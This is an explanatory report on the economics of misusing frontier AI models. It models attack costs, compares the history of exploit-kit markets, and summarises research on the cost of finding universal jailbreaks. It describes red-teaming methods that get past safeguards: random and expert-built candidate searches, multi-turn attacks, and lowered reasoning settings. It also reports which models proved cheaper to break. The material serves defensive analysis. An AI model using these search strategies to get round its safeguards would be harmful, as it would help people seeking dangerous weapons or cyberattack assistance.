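# How Falling Attack Costs Change Who Can Misuse Frontier AI Models

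## What is an attack cost, and why does it matter who can pay it?

The economics of AI misuse is the study of what it costs an attacker to use an AI model to cause harm, who can meet that cost, and how defenders can raise it. It borrows from the economics of crime, which treats an offence as a choice with benefits and costs, and from computer security, where engineers have long rated a system by its work factor, the effort it takes to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI models should also measure this effort. It gives the example of someone asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One model complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries scores both as total failures, although the second took ten times the work to break, a difference that matters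 to an attacker with a limited budget.

### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as the latest models behind Claude or ChatGPT. Its developer adds safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter what users send and what the model returns, and ban users who keep making dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

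A single forbidden answer is rarely worth much to someone planning serious harm, because the plan will raise dozens of further questions. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Researchers define the term differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of four frontier models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the jailbreak must be trivial to apply and the answers must match what the model would give without safeguards.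 Cost estimates for a "universal jailbreak" can therefore refer to quite different capabilities.

The closest equivalent of a jailbreak in ordinary computer crime is an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Both can take a lot of work to find and very little to reuse. This is why criminals could rent out packages of exploits, called exploit kits, to people who could not have written them.

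Some capable models are outside their developers' control. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas users reach a closed model only through an interface its developer runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that an open-weight release is permanent. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban anyone, fix a weakness or withdraw the model, and people who have the weights can often reverse its refusal training with little effort.

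### Types of attacker

Security agencies usually sort attackers by their resources. *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* (2024), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts highly capable states at the top, other capable states, organised crime and companies that sell to states in the middle, and less-skilled hackers-for-hire below them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) uses a scale that runs from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. It describes the top class as comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND built that scale to analyse model theft, and most misuse doesn't require resources like those of the top class.

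Four types of attacker are enough for most questions about cost. A novice has little relevant skill and a small budget; Clymer and colleagues set the limit at $30,000 and imagine a person acting alone. A criminal business attacks repeatedly for profit and drops a method that stops making money. A skilled group can find its own jailbreaks and may want something other than money, but it has limited people and time. A state has plenty of skill and money and rarely fears arrest.

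A change in price affects some of these types of attacker much more than others. *Security Without Detection* (2025) proposes protecting small networked devices by making repeated access expensive. In its calculations, attackers pay at least 100 times what the defender pays, even under pessimistic assumptions, which should deter anyone who values the target at less than $10,000. It should not deter states, for which one more attack costs almost nothing. Frontier models are very different from these devices, but raising prices probably has the same limit there and deters only attackers for whom an attack is barely worth the price.

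### The parts of the cost

Attack cost is everything an attacker spends on an attempt. It helps to divide it according to who pays and how often.

The discovery cost, F, is the cost of finding a working jailbreak. Someone has to pay it only once, however many people then use the jailbreak. The cost per use, c, is what each attacker must spend anew on an account, computing, labour, and whatever else the attack needs besides the model. Expected punishment, s, is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Prison is the obvious penalty, but the hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe also bans accounts, checks identities so that banned users cannot easily return, and reports the worst cases to the police. The evasion cost is the part of all these costs that goes towards getting past safeguards.

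An attacker acts when

p × B > F/n + c + s

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the value of success to the attacker, and n is the number of people who share the discovery.

Most of this condition comes from older writing on crime. Jeremy Bentham, as quoted by Devlin, held that people commit a crime when the profit outweighs the pain of the punishment. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) argued more broadly that a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. So c should include the attacker's labour, valued at whatever the attacker gives up to do it. For jailbreaks, the most important term is F/n, because copying a jailbreak costs next to nothing.

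A hypothetical example shows how much that term matters. Suppose F is $14,000, c is $50, s is $100 and p × B is $400. The discovery cost, F, is close to the lower bound that FAR.AI estimated for the best-defended models it tested, compared with $58 for the weakest-defended. The other figures are made up.

| People sharing the discovery (n) | Share of discovery cost (F/n) | Total cost to each | Does an attacker with p × B = $400 act? |
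|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $14,150 | No |
| 10 | $1,400 | $1,550 | No |
| 56 | $250 | $400 | No, but only just |
| 100 | $140 | $290 | Yes |
| 1,000 | $14 | $164 | Yes |

A lone attacker doesn't act because the attack would cost far more than its expected gain. When 100 people share the discovery, with no change to the model or its safeguards, each pays $290 for an expected gain of $400, so all of them act.

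To put the attack out of reach of those 100 people again, a defender could make the jailbreak harder to find, which would mean raising F by $11,000, or make each use more expensive or riskier, which would mean adding only $110 per person. With 1,000 people sharing, the figures are $236,000 and $236. Sharing spreads any increase in F across the group, but each person still bears c and s in full. Raising c or s isn't necessarily the better buy, though, because imposing $110 on every attacker may cost the developer far more than $110 each, and some of the burden will fall on honest users.

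F/n is an average, and the price a seller charges may differ from it, because the seller wants a margin and has to guess n in advance. If the finder posts the jailbreak publicly, later users pay none of F and only c + s, which is $150 here. In some attacks, the jailbreak is a minor expense. If the example also required $30,000 of laboratory equipment, a free jailbreak would reduce a lone attacker's total cost by less than a third.

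### Repair and punishment

The condition treats B and n as fixed, but a developer that repairs weaknesses quickly can shrink both. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) adds time to the attacker's decision. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender first chooses how fast to find weaknesses, at rate m, and how fast to repair them after a break-in, at rate μ. The attacker sees these choices and decides how much effort to put into searching. Each unit of effort costs c_A and adds r to the attacker's rate of discovery, and a working attack earns v per unit of time it stays usable.

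The first sliver of effort then brings in v × r / (m × μ) per unit. If that is no more than c_A, searching never pays, so the attacker gives up exactly when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c_A

The two defensive rates are multiplied together, so doubling the speed of repair deters attackers as much as doubling the speed of discovery. Faster repair lowers B by cutting the time in which the attacker can profit. Better discovery may at first make an attacker who has not given up search harder to stay ahead, but it never raises the chance of a break-in.

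Majumdar and Chavan model a single attacker who bears the whole cost of the search, so their threshold does not depend on n. When attackers share the cost, fast repair also limits how many people can use a jailbreak before it stops working. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' scheme updates its models every 24 hours. If a repair in the invented example arrived after 40 people had bought the jailbreak, each would have had to pay $350 to cover the discovery, for a total of $500 per person. That is more than the $400 an attacker expects to gain, so a seller who foresaw the repair would not have searched for the jailbreak.

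Offenders may also respond differently to two punishments with the same expected value. For example, a certain $100 loss and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 both give s = $100. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes across American states in which the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. He takes this as a sign that offenders like risk. If people who misuse models are similar, a near-certain ban will deter them more than a rare prosecution with the same expected punishment. This inference is tentative, because those crimes are so different from model misuse.

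### Attackers who do not want money

B can include things other than money. Becker counts an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", and psychic income can include revenge, status or advancing a cause. For an attacker with such motives, B is the most they would give up, in any form, to succeed. Clymer and colleagues measure B in time. They ask experts on each threat how long novices would be willing to spend on an attempt, and treat the answer as a distribution because a few people will persist far longer than the rest.

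The condition is circular if B is defined as whatever makes an attack worthwhile, because anyone who attacks must then have had a high enough B, and the condition can never be wrong. It is informative only if B is estimated from evidence other than the attack it is meant to explain. Expert surveys provide such evidence, but it is weak, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

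An attacker may also be unable to afford an attack that is worth the cost to him. Suppose another invented attacker has a p × B of $100,000 but only $5,000 in savings. The lone attack in the table is worth it to him, but he can't afford it. If three people split the cost of discovery, his cash outlay falls to about $4,720, which he can afford. A profit-seeker with a p × B of $400 needed 57 people to split it. So a modest amount of sharing, well short of a mass market, may be enough for the people with the strongest motives to afford an attack.

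### Skill, time and money

Attackers can only partly trade skill, time and money for one another, though pricing every part of the cost in dollars suggests they can do so freely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes one test in which an expert needed over seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. At, say, $100 an hour, the expert's time comes to about $700. But a novice with $700 can buy a jailbreak only if an expert is willing to sell one and the novice can find that seller and tell a real product from a fake. FAR.AI similarly notes that its own dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its tools and are not market prices.

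Time is also an imperfect replacement. A patient novice can learn, but bans interrupt the learning and fixes make some of it obsolete. Money buys more where a market exists, but the developer can undermine that market. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer buys jailbreaks itself whenever the price falls to a level a novice could afford.

Skill also affects the condition through p, because someone who gets an answer out of a model still has to use it. AISI warns that its measure of whether a model complies does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. Better models may make their answers easier for novices to use. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted by the security association ASIS, says that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise by interpreting scattered information and tailoring it to a particular task. If so,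 p rises for the novice even if the price of a jailbreak doesn't change.

### Who enters, and what to do about it

When attack costs fall, defenders need to know who the new attackers will be and which defence will prevent the most harm for each extra dollar. The answers depend on each other. A defence that adds a few hundred dollars to every attempt is valuable against novices but nearly useless against states. In *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of state and non-state attackers the means to break into systems. That forecast gives little indication of how many of them would find an attack worthwhile.

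It is unclear whether attack costs are falling overall, because their parts can move in opposite directions. On biological misuse, AISI found that the expert effort needed for a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading models released six months apart. It saw much less progress in other domains and on some other developers' models. The cost of using a model, however, has dropped. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. Expected punishment probably differs more between models than between years, since a developer can ban and report the users of a closed model but cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. Even if F rises forty-fold, each attacker's share of it falls if a hundred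 times as many people split it.

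## What happened to prices and attacks when exploits were sold in kits?

Exploit kits are a well-documented case of many attackers sharing the cost of one discovery. The first kits, such as MPack, appeared around 2006, and the trade flourished for about a decade. Researchers recorded the prices customers paid and, less completely, the attacks that followed.

A kit attacked people through their web browsers. The victim opened a page, often on an ordinary site that someone had hacked, and the page silently redirected the browser to a server running the kit. The kit checked the victim's operating system, browser and plug-ins (add-on programs such as Flash and Java) and chose an exploit to match. If the victim had not installed the update that fixed the flaw, the exploit could install whatever malicious program the kit's customer had supplied.

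### Who did what

Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, called this trade exploit-as-a-service and described how criminals divided the work. The kit's author assembled and updated the exploits. A kit called Blackhole introduced a rental model in which the author also ran the server and registered its web addresses. The renter supplied the malicious program and had to find victims or pay someone else to find them. Traffic brokers bought visits from website owners, and one broker paid between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits. Some services sold finished infections, so the customer only had to supply a program and pay.

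Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that it infected 9–14% of visitors, so a thousand visits yielded 90 to 140 infected computers. The traffic cost roughly one to three cents per infected computer. The renter's real cost was higher, because brokers took a margin and the cheapest traffic was probably the least vulnerable, but finding victims was clearly not the expensive part.

To see how many criminals relied on kits, Grier and colleagues took 77,353 malicious web addresses that Google had flagged in the spring of 2012. They used an isolated system to run the programs that these and other kit addresses installed, and identified 32 families of malware. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the domains at the end of the chain of redirects and installed the widest range of families. About 47% of the domains where the chain began led to a recognisable kit. Another 49% led straight to a program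 file, so the researchers could not tell whether a kit had been involved. Their summary attributes 92% of the addresses to nine kits, but that figure seems to include the direct links. Kits also varied a lot in how widely they were shared. For Incognito, the second most popular kit, 92% of the domains leading to it delivered the same password stealer, SpyEye.

Keeping a kit running took constant work because the domains that hosted the exploits lasted a median of 2.5 hours. A renter working alone would have spent much of the day setting up new ones, but the kit's author did this for all the renters. Blocking a domain also didn't fix the flaw in victims' browsers, so the kit could continue from another address. In the terms of Majumdar and Chavan's model, defenders removed the servers quickly but repaired the weakness slowly.

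### Who paid for the exploits

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, in October 2013. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that he had more than 1,000 customers, charged $500 to $700 a month and earned $50,000 a month. That is less than $50 a month per customer, so the figures are consistent only if many of the customers had stopped renting or held cheaper long-term licences.

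Most kit authors paid little for discovery. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports that Dan Guido, head of the security firm Trail of Bits, analyzed 18 exploits used in the 20 leading kits and traced the crucial code in every one to a researcher's publication, a security company's blog or an espionage campaign. Other people had already paid F, so the kit authors only had to package the result. The exploits they got this way were cheap but poor. Guido found that most were unreliable and that eight worked only on Windows XP, by then an old system.

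Paunch did pay for new exploits for his richest customers. He rented out a second kit, Cool, for $10,000 a month, and only two gangs seemed to be using it. In early 2013, KrebsOnSecurity found that an associate of his had announced a $100,000 budget for unpublished browser flaws. The two gangs had paid for exclusive use of Cool's exploits, but publicity ended that. A French researcher, Kafeine, noticed that when he publicly described a new exploit in Cool, Blackhole's much poorer customers soon got it too, in one case about a week later. If 1,000 customers had split the whole $100,000 budget, each would have paid $100, half the price of a week's hosting on Blackhole.

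### Prices in a Russian market

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) has the most detailed price data. Allodi studied a Russian-language forum, which he calls RuMarket to protect his anonymity there. Its administrators admitted only people with a record on related hacking forums, and he needed about six months and some knowledge of Russian to build a credible identity. He then collected adverts and discussions posted between July 2010 and April 2017.

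Allodi searched for adverts that gave a flaw's official identification number, which buyers used to check what they were getting. He left out sellers the forum had banned or other members had reported as cheats. This left 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities (flaws in software made by Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle). A standalone package contained code that the buyer had to adapt and deliver to victims. A malware package built an exploit into a malicious program, usually to give that program more control over an infected computer.

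| Type of package | Packages | Median price | Price range | Median number of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit (three weeks' rent) | 6 | $400 | $150–$2,000 | 7 |
| Malware package | 6 | $1,250 | $420–$4,000 | 1 |
| Standalone exploit | 26 | $3,000 | $100–$8,000 | 1 |

The gap between $400 and $3,000 exaggerates how much cheaper kits were, because the buyer of a standalone exploit could keep it, while a kit's renter had to pay again after three weeks. At the median prices, total rent would exceed the purchase price after about 22 weeks. But the rent also covered hosting and updates, which a buyer had to arrange separately. Kits clearly reduced the money and skill an attacker needed to start, which matters most to a novice.

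Kit prices fell by roughly a quarter a year on Allodi's trend line, while prices for malware packages rose by about half each year. Prices for standalone exploits also seemed to rise, but the increase was not statistically significant. Allodi concludes that mass-market attack tools were becoming more accessible and specialised ones more expensive.

The evidence that kit prices fell comes from only six kits, and Allodi dropped one of them from the trend as an outlier. Prices elsewhere don't show a steady decline. According to Grier and colleagues, a licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 two years later. *New Kit, Same Player*, a review of 2016 by the security company Recorded Future, found weekly rents from $200 for the RIG kit to $1,500 for Neutrino. Prices varied so much in a single year that Allodi's trend could simply reflect which kits were advertised on RuMarket.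 The evidence that kits lowered the cost of entry is therefore better than the evidence that they kept getting cheaper.

Sellers also had a reason to prefer this market to legal ones. Allodi compares the prices he found with Google's rewards for reporting flaws in its Chrome browser, most of which were $1,000 or less. The median price he found for a single exploit was about $2,000. A criminal could also sell the same exploit to several buyers, whereas a company pays for a flaw once.

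### Were cheaper exploits used more?

Allodi then checked which exploits the security company Symantec had detected in attacks at scale. He used the 78 that had been on the market for at least a year, to give Symantec time to notice them. It had detected 66 of the 78. He fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an event to several factors at once:

log(odds of detection at scale) = 6.75 + 1.10 × log(replies) − 1.01 × log(price) − 2.41 × N

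"Replies" is the number of responses to the advert, "price" is what the buyer paid up front for the whole package, and N is 1 if the flaw's severity score is below 9 out of 10 and 0 otherwise.

Because price enters as a logarithm, doubling it multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of −1.01, or about one half. The probability falls by less than half. For example, 66 detections in 78 are odds of 5.5 to 1, or a probability of 85%. Halving those odds gives 2.75 to 1, or a probability of 73%. The estimate has a standard error of 0.44, so a doubling of price could plausibly go with anything from a 9% to a 73% reduction in the odds.

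We would expect this pattern if attackers weighed costs against gains, but Allodi says his data cannot establish a cause. Kits were cheap, but they were also designed to attack large numbers of people, so an exploit in a kit would probably have reached Symantec's records even if the rent had been higher. The regression does not control for the type of package. Widespread use could also lower an exploit's price, because defenders learn to detect it and the seller has to charge less. And a seller may charge more for an exploit because few people will use it, as Paunch did with Cool.

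The sample is also limited, because only 12 of the 78 exploits went undetected and some target the same vulnerability. Allodi averaged the figures for each vulnerability to remove the overlap, which left 51 cases and a slightly stronger effect of price. He could not correct for all the adverts coming from one forum. Symantec's data record whether mass attacks occurred, but not targeted attacks, how many attackers used an exploit or how much damage they did. So the regression supports the view that upfront price matters, but defenders can't use it to estimate how many attacks a given price rise would prevent.

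### How long exploits took to spread

When a standalone exploit first went on sale, the flaw behind it had been public for a median of 75 days, compared with 294 days for exploits that first appeared in a kit. Kit renters were therefore mostly attacking people who had ignored an update for months.

The two medians describe different exploits, because Allodi counted each vulnerability only where it first appeared. The 219-day difference between them therefore doesn't measure how long an exploit took to pass from standalone buyers to kit renters. The kits that entered the market around 2011 also included exploits for many old flaws, including one from 2006, which probably raised the kits' median. Allodi estimates that the age of new exploits on the market fell by about 30% a year over the whole period.

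Some exploits moved from specialists to the mass market, but there was no single route from expensive to cheap. Allodi suggests that kit authors may have picked the most reliable standalone exploits for wider use, though his list of repackaged vulnerabilities only partly supports this. Of the 57 vulnerabilities, 23 appeared in more than one package. Four of these went from a standalone package to a kit, five went from a kit to a standalone package, and four others went from standalone packages into malware. Exploits clearly spread by reuse, and three quarters of the reappearances came within about six months.

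Exploits for older flaws sold for less, but nearly all of that effect came from Oracle's Java. Across all standalone exploits, doubling the age of the flaw went with a price about 20% lower. When Allodi let the effect differ by software maker, the drop was about 60% for Java and close to zero for Microsoft and Adobe products. He had only five Java exploits, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The contrast makes sense, though, because an exploit is worth money for as long as enough people run the flawed software, even if its maker published a fix long ago.

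### Why the kits declined

The market lost several of its main suppliers in 2016. The security company Proofpoint measured a 93% fall in kit activity between January and September, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically*. Proofpoint's *Where Have All Exploit Kits Gone* traces the closures. A kit called Nuclear almost completely shut down in May and June, around the time that researchers at the security firm Check Point analysed its operations. Angler vanished in June. Neutrino stopped in September, after Cisco and the web host GoDaddy disrupted the advertising campaigns that sent it victims.

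Angler was the largest loss. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, put its share of all kit traffic at around two thirds in the first three months of that year. It disappeared around the time Russian police arrested 50 people in connection with malware called Lurk, though Sophos, another security company, warned then that the timing did not prove the arrests were the cause. The earlier arrest of Paunch had not ended the market, since Dark Reading puts the peak of kit traffic in 2015, two years later.

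By 2016, however, a replacement kit had much less to attack. Java exploits had dropped sharply on Allodi's market after 2013, when browsers began to block plug-ins and Oracle tightened Java's default settings. That left kits dependent on Flash, which accounted for 13 of the 17 vulnerabilities that kits added in 2015, according to Trend Micro. Users then changed browsers, and the two Microsoft browsers that kits mainly attacked had only 19% of the desktop market by May 2017. *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* (2017), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, notes that kits were largely ineffective against Chrome. No major kit had included a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that has no fix yet, for more than a year.

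The changes to browsers reduced p, the chance of success in the attacker's condition, for every renter at once. Sharing an exploit among more renters could not offset that, because it does not make a broken exploit work again. Blocking a plug-in also protected against its undiscovered flaws, whereas an ordinary update fixes only known ones.

RIG took over much of Angler's business, but its activity fell by about half after one long-running criminal campaign disappeared at the end of March 2017, and by half again the next month when another moved to fake technical support. These two customers had probably accounted for about three quarters of RIG's traffic. Unit 42 found other criminals turning to spam and to fake installers that tricked people into infecting themselves. Because some attackers switched methods, the end of most kits did not bring an equal fall in crime.

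Recorded Future's *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) found that most of the kits still active circulated privately among closed groups. Kit authors usually limited themselves to 25 or 30 clients for security reasons and checked each one's skills and reputation. The more customers a kit has, the more likely defenders or the police are to notice it. Paunch had accepted that risk with more than 1,000 customers, but most of his successors didn't. Prices had also risen between versions, from $700 to $1,200 a month for RIG and from $900 to $1,300 for Fallout, a newer kit. Even a beginner who could afford Fallout would have found it hard to become a client without a reputation.

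### What exploits cost later

Later surveys cover exploits in general rather than kits. Fuentes and Ding followed criminal forums from January 2019 to December 2020 for Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*. Buyers typically offered $2,000 for an exploit of a known flaw, which is close to Allodi's median for a single exploit, and more than $10,000 for a zero-day. Subscriptions to tools that build malicious documents cost $60 to $2,000 a month. As with kits, the seller kept the tools updated, so people with little skill could use them.

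Individual exploits could lose value fast. In February 2020 a seller asked $20,000 for a zero-day exploit against Zyxel storage devices. Zyxel fixed the flaw within weeks, and another seller then advertised an exploit for $10,000. By August a buyer was offering up to $2,000. The last figure is a bid and the others are asking prices, so the price probably fell by less than 90%. Other exploits held their value better. One for the Linux flaw Dirty COW still had an asking price of $3,000 more than two years after the flaw became public. Fuentes and Ding point out that an old flaw can become more dangerous as the price of its exploit drops, because more criminals can afford it while many machines remain unrepaired. Defenders can use exploit prices to decide which flaws to fix first.

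Fuentes and Ding also saw sellers moving from exploits to access. A seller would break into a company and then sell the way in, usually for more than $1,000. One offered access to a French bank for $1,200 and to a Polish one for $1,500. Someone who rented a kit still had to find victims and hope the exploit worked on them, while a buyer of access paid for a break-in that had already succeeded. Access was also easier to check, since a screenshot was often enough proof. Recorded Future thought this trade was the most likely reason for the overall decline of public kits.

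The most recent of these surveys, *Dark Deals* by Pavlovskaia and Belousov (2024) of the security company Kaspersky, counted 414 adverts to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and May 2024, some of them probably duplicates. For exploits that give an attacker fuller control of a Windows computer, sellers asked $60,000 to $250,000 if the flaw was a zero-day and $500 to $10,000 if it had recently become public. Nobody knows how many sales took place at those prices. Scams are common, and most sellers will deal only through a middleman who holds the money until the buyer has the goods. At these asking prices, a novice with Clymer and colleagues' $30,000 budget could not afford the zero-day exploit but could buy the one for the published flaw. That exploit would work only on computers whose owners had not yet installed a fix.

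## What does it cost to break a frontier model's safeguards?

Criminal forums list asking prices for exploits. For jailbreaks, better evidence comes from researchers who set out to find them and recorded the money, time or computation it took.

### FAR.AI's search

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's tests on four developers' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team could only try a sample. A program assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 from the building blocks that usually work.

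The candidates had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that gave no motive, and the other half made the harmful aim obvious. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the dangerous detail, and an answer counted only if it passed all three checks.

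Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so candidates went through three rounds. In each domain, a candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of finding one | Estimated cost of finding the first, by domain (without biology) |
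|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random candidates were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The expert's gains were mostly in domains where random search had already done well, so the expert was probably exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. This kind of expertise did not help against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

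Grok 4.5 sometimes answered without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI repeated each request ten times, Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

In biology, no candidate jailbreak was universal against any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working across every domain, but that can't be true of biology if the attack has to be universal. Developers also filter biology most heavily. Without a jailbreak, filters stopped at least 80% of the biological requests to each model before it answered, while Gemini's filters stopped almost nothing in the other domains. But filters can't fully explain which domains resisted jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped very few chemical requests, yet no jailbreak worked on it in chemistry. Grok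 4.5's filters stopped 39% of chemical requests, yet FAR.AI estimated that chemistry was its cheapest domain to break.

Grading errors may explain part of the biology result. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and agreed with the automated graders on 89% of them, but in biology the graders missed a third of the real successes. If they missed a third of every candidate's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten expert-built candidates did pass in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, such errors make jailbreaks look rarer, and so more expensive, than they are. The errors probably matter less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because when staff checked 100 random answers each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreak either.

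### The cost formula

The averages of $58 and $278 are simply what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, however, and ten slight variations on a jailbreak are hardly ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to find the first one in a given domain. Their imagined attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test only on those that succeed at least half the time. The expected cost is

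cost = a × t × (V / W) × d

The price of one attempt, a, depends on the length of the request and the answer and on what the developer charges for them.

The average number of attempts per candidate is t = 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the share of candidates that pass the short test. By a standard calculation, the longer test needs 103 requests to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with error rates of 5% in one direction and 20% in the other.

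An attacker should expect to try V / W candidates to find one that passes both tests, where V is the number of candidates in the pool and W is the number expected to pass. If 20 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker will try about 50.

The last factor, d, corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates have no distinctive building blocks in common and rises as they become more similar. This is the most debatable part of the formula, because duplicates wouldn't lengthen the search for someone drawing at random from exactly this pool. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, who might not have the one idea that all the successes share.

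Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, a tenth of the candidates pass the short test, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both, and d is 2. Then t is 17.5 and the expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about $88. An attacker who skipped the short test would make 103 attempts on every candidate and pay about $515. The saving was similar in FAR.AI's data, where the median cost across domains for Grok 4.5 was $164 with the short test and $925 without it.

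The cheapest domain can differ between the two methods. FAR.AI presents cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with a simple average of $24, but the formula gives $206, the highest of the four domains where any attack worked. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates or may have only just passed. The order of the models is the same under both methods, and it also held whenever Timm and colleagues changed an assumption. By the formula, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

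### What the $14,200 figure means

A search that finds no working jailbreaks limits how common they are likely to be, but doesn't prove that none exist. If a pool should yield three successes on average, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. So after a search with no successes, one can be 95% confident that the expected number was below three. Timm and colleagues substitute three for W and get about $14,200.

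The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. Even if the true average were exactly $14,200, someone who stopped after spending $1,420 would have nearly a 10% chance of success. If ten people each spent that much on separate searches and shared what they found, there would be about a 63% chance that they would all have a jailbreak.

The true average could also be far higher. The bound is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it can't be used to rank them. The bound also depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many candidates without success, the bound would have been ten times as high, even with the same safeguards.

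The bound also does not apply to narrower jailbreaks. F5 (2026), a security company, recounts how US export controls led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026. Anthropic objected that a non-universal jailbreak, of a kind that affects every deployed model, did not justify a recall. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, counts individual successes. In its November 2026 results, attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on 2.9% of attempts. Someone who needs the answer to a single question may not have to pay for a universal jailbreak.

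### What the dollar figures leave out

The attacker in the formula already has FAR.AI's software, test requests and graders. Anyone else could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching, according to FAR.AI's announcement, but would still have to combine them and check the results. The formula also leaves out labour, accounts and punishment. Confirming one jailbreak requires 103 harmful requests, and a developer that bans people quickly could force the attacker to start again with new accounts several times.

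Other omissions make the figures too high. FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's refusals. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks cost more to run, but they can succeed where fixed ones fail, and automated tools can now do much of the search for attacks that work.

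A model that resists single-message attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks that continue over several messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the two kinds of attack on 15 closed models. With the longer attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 11% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4. However, all three of Amazon's models resisted the longer attacks better.

The cost of a jailbreak also depends on the model's settings. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest level of reasoning, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. Cisco found that longer attacks on an older model, Grok 4.1 Fast, succeeded 45 percentage points less often with reasoning switched on. An attacker who can turn reasoning down may therefore find a jailbreak for less than FAR.AI did.

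### Hours of expert work

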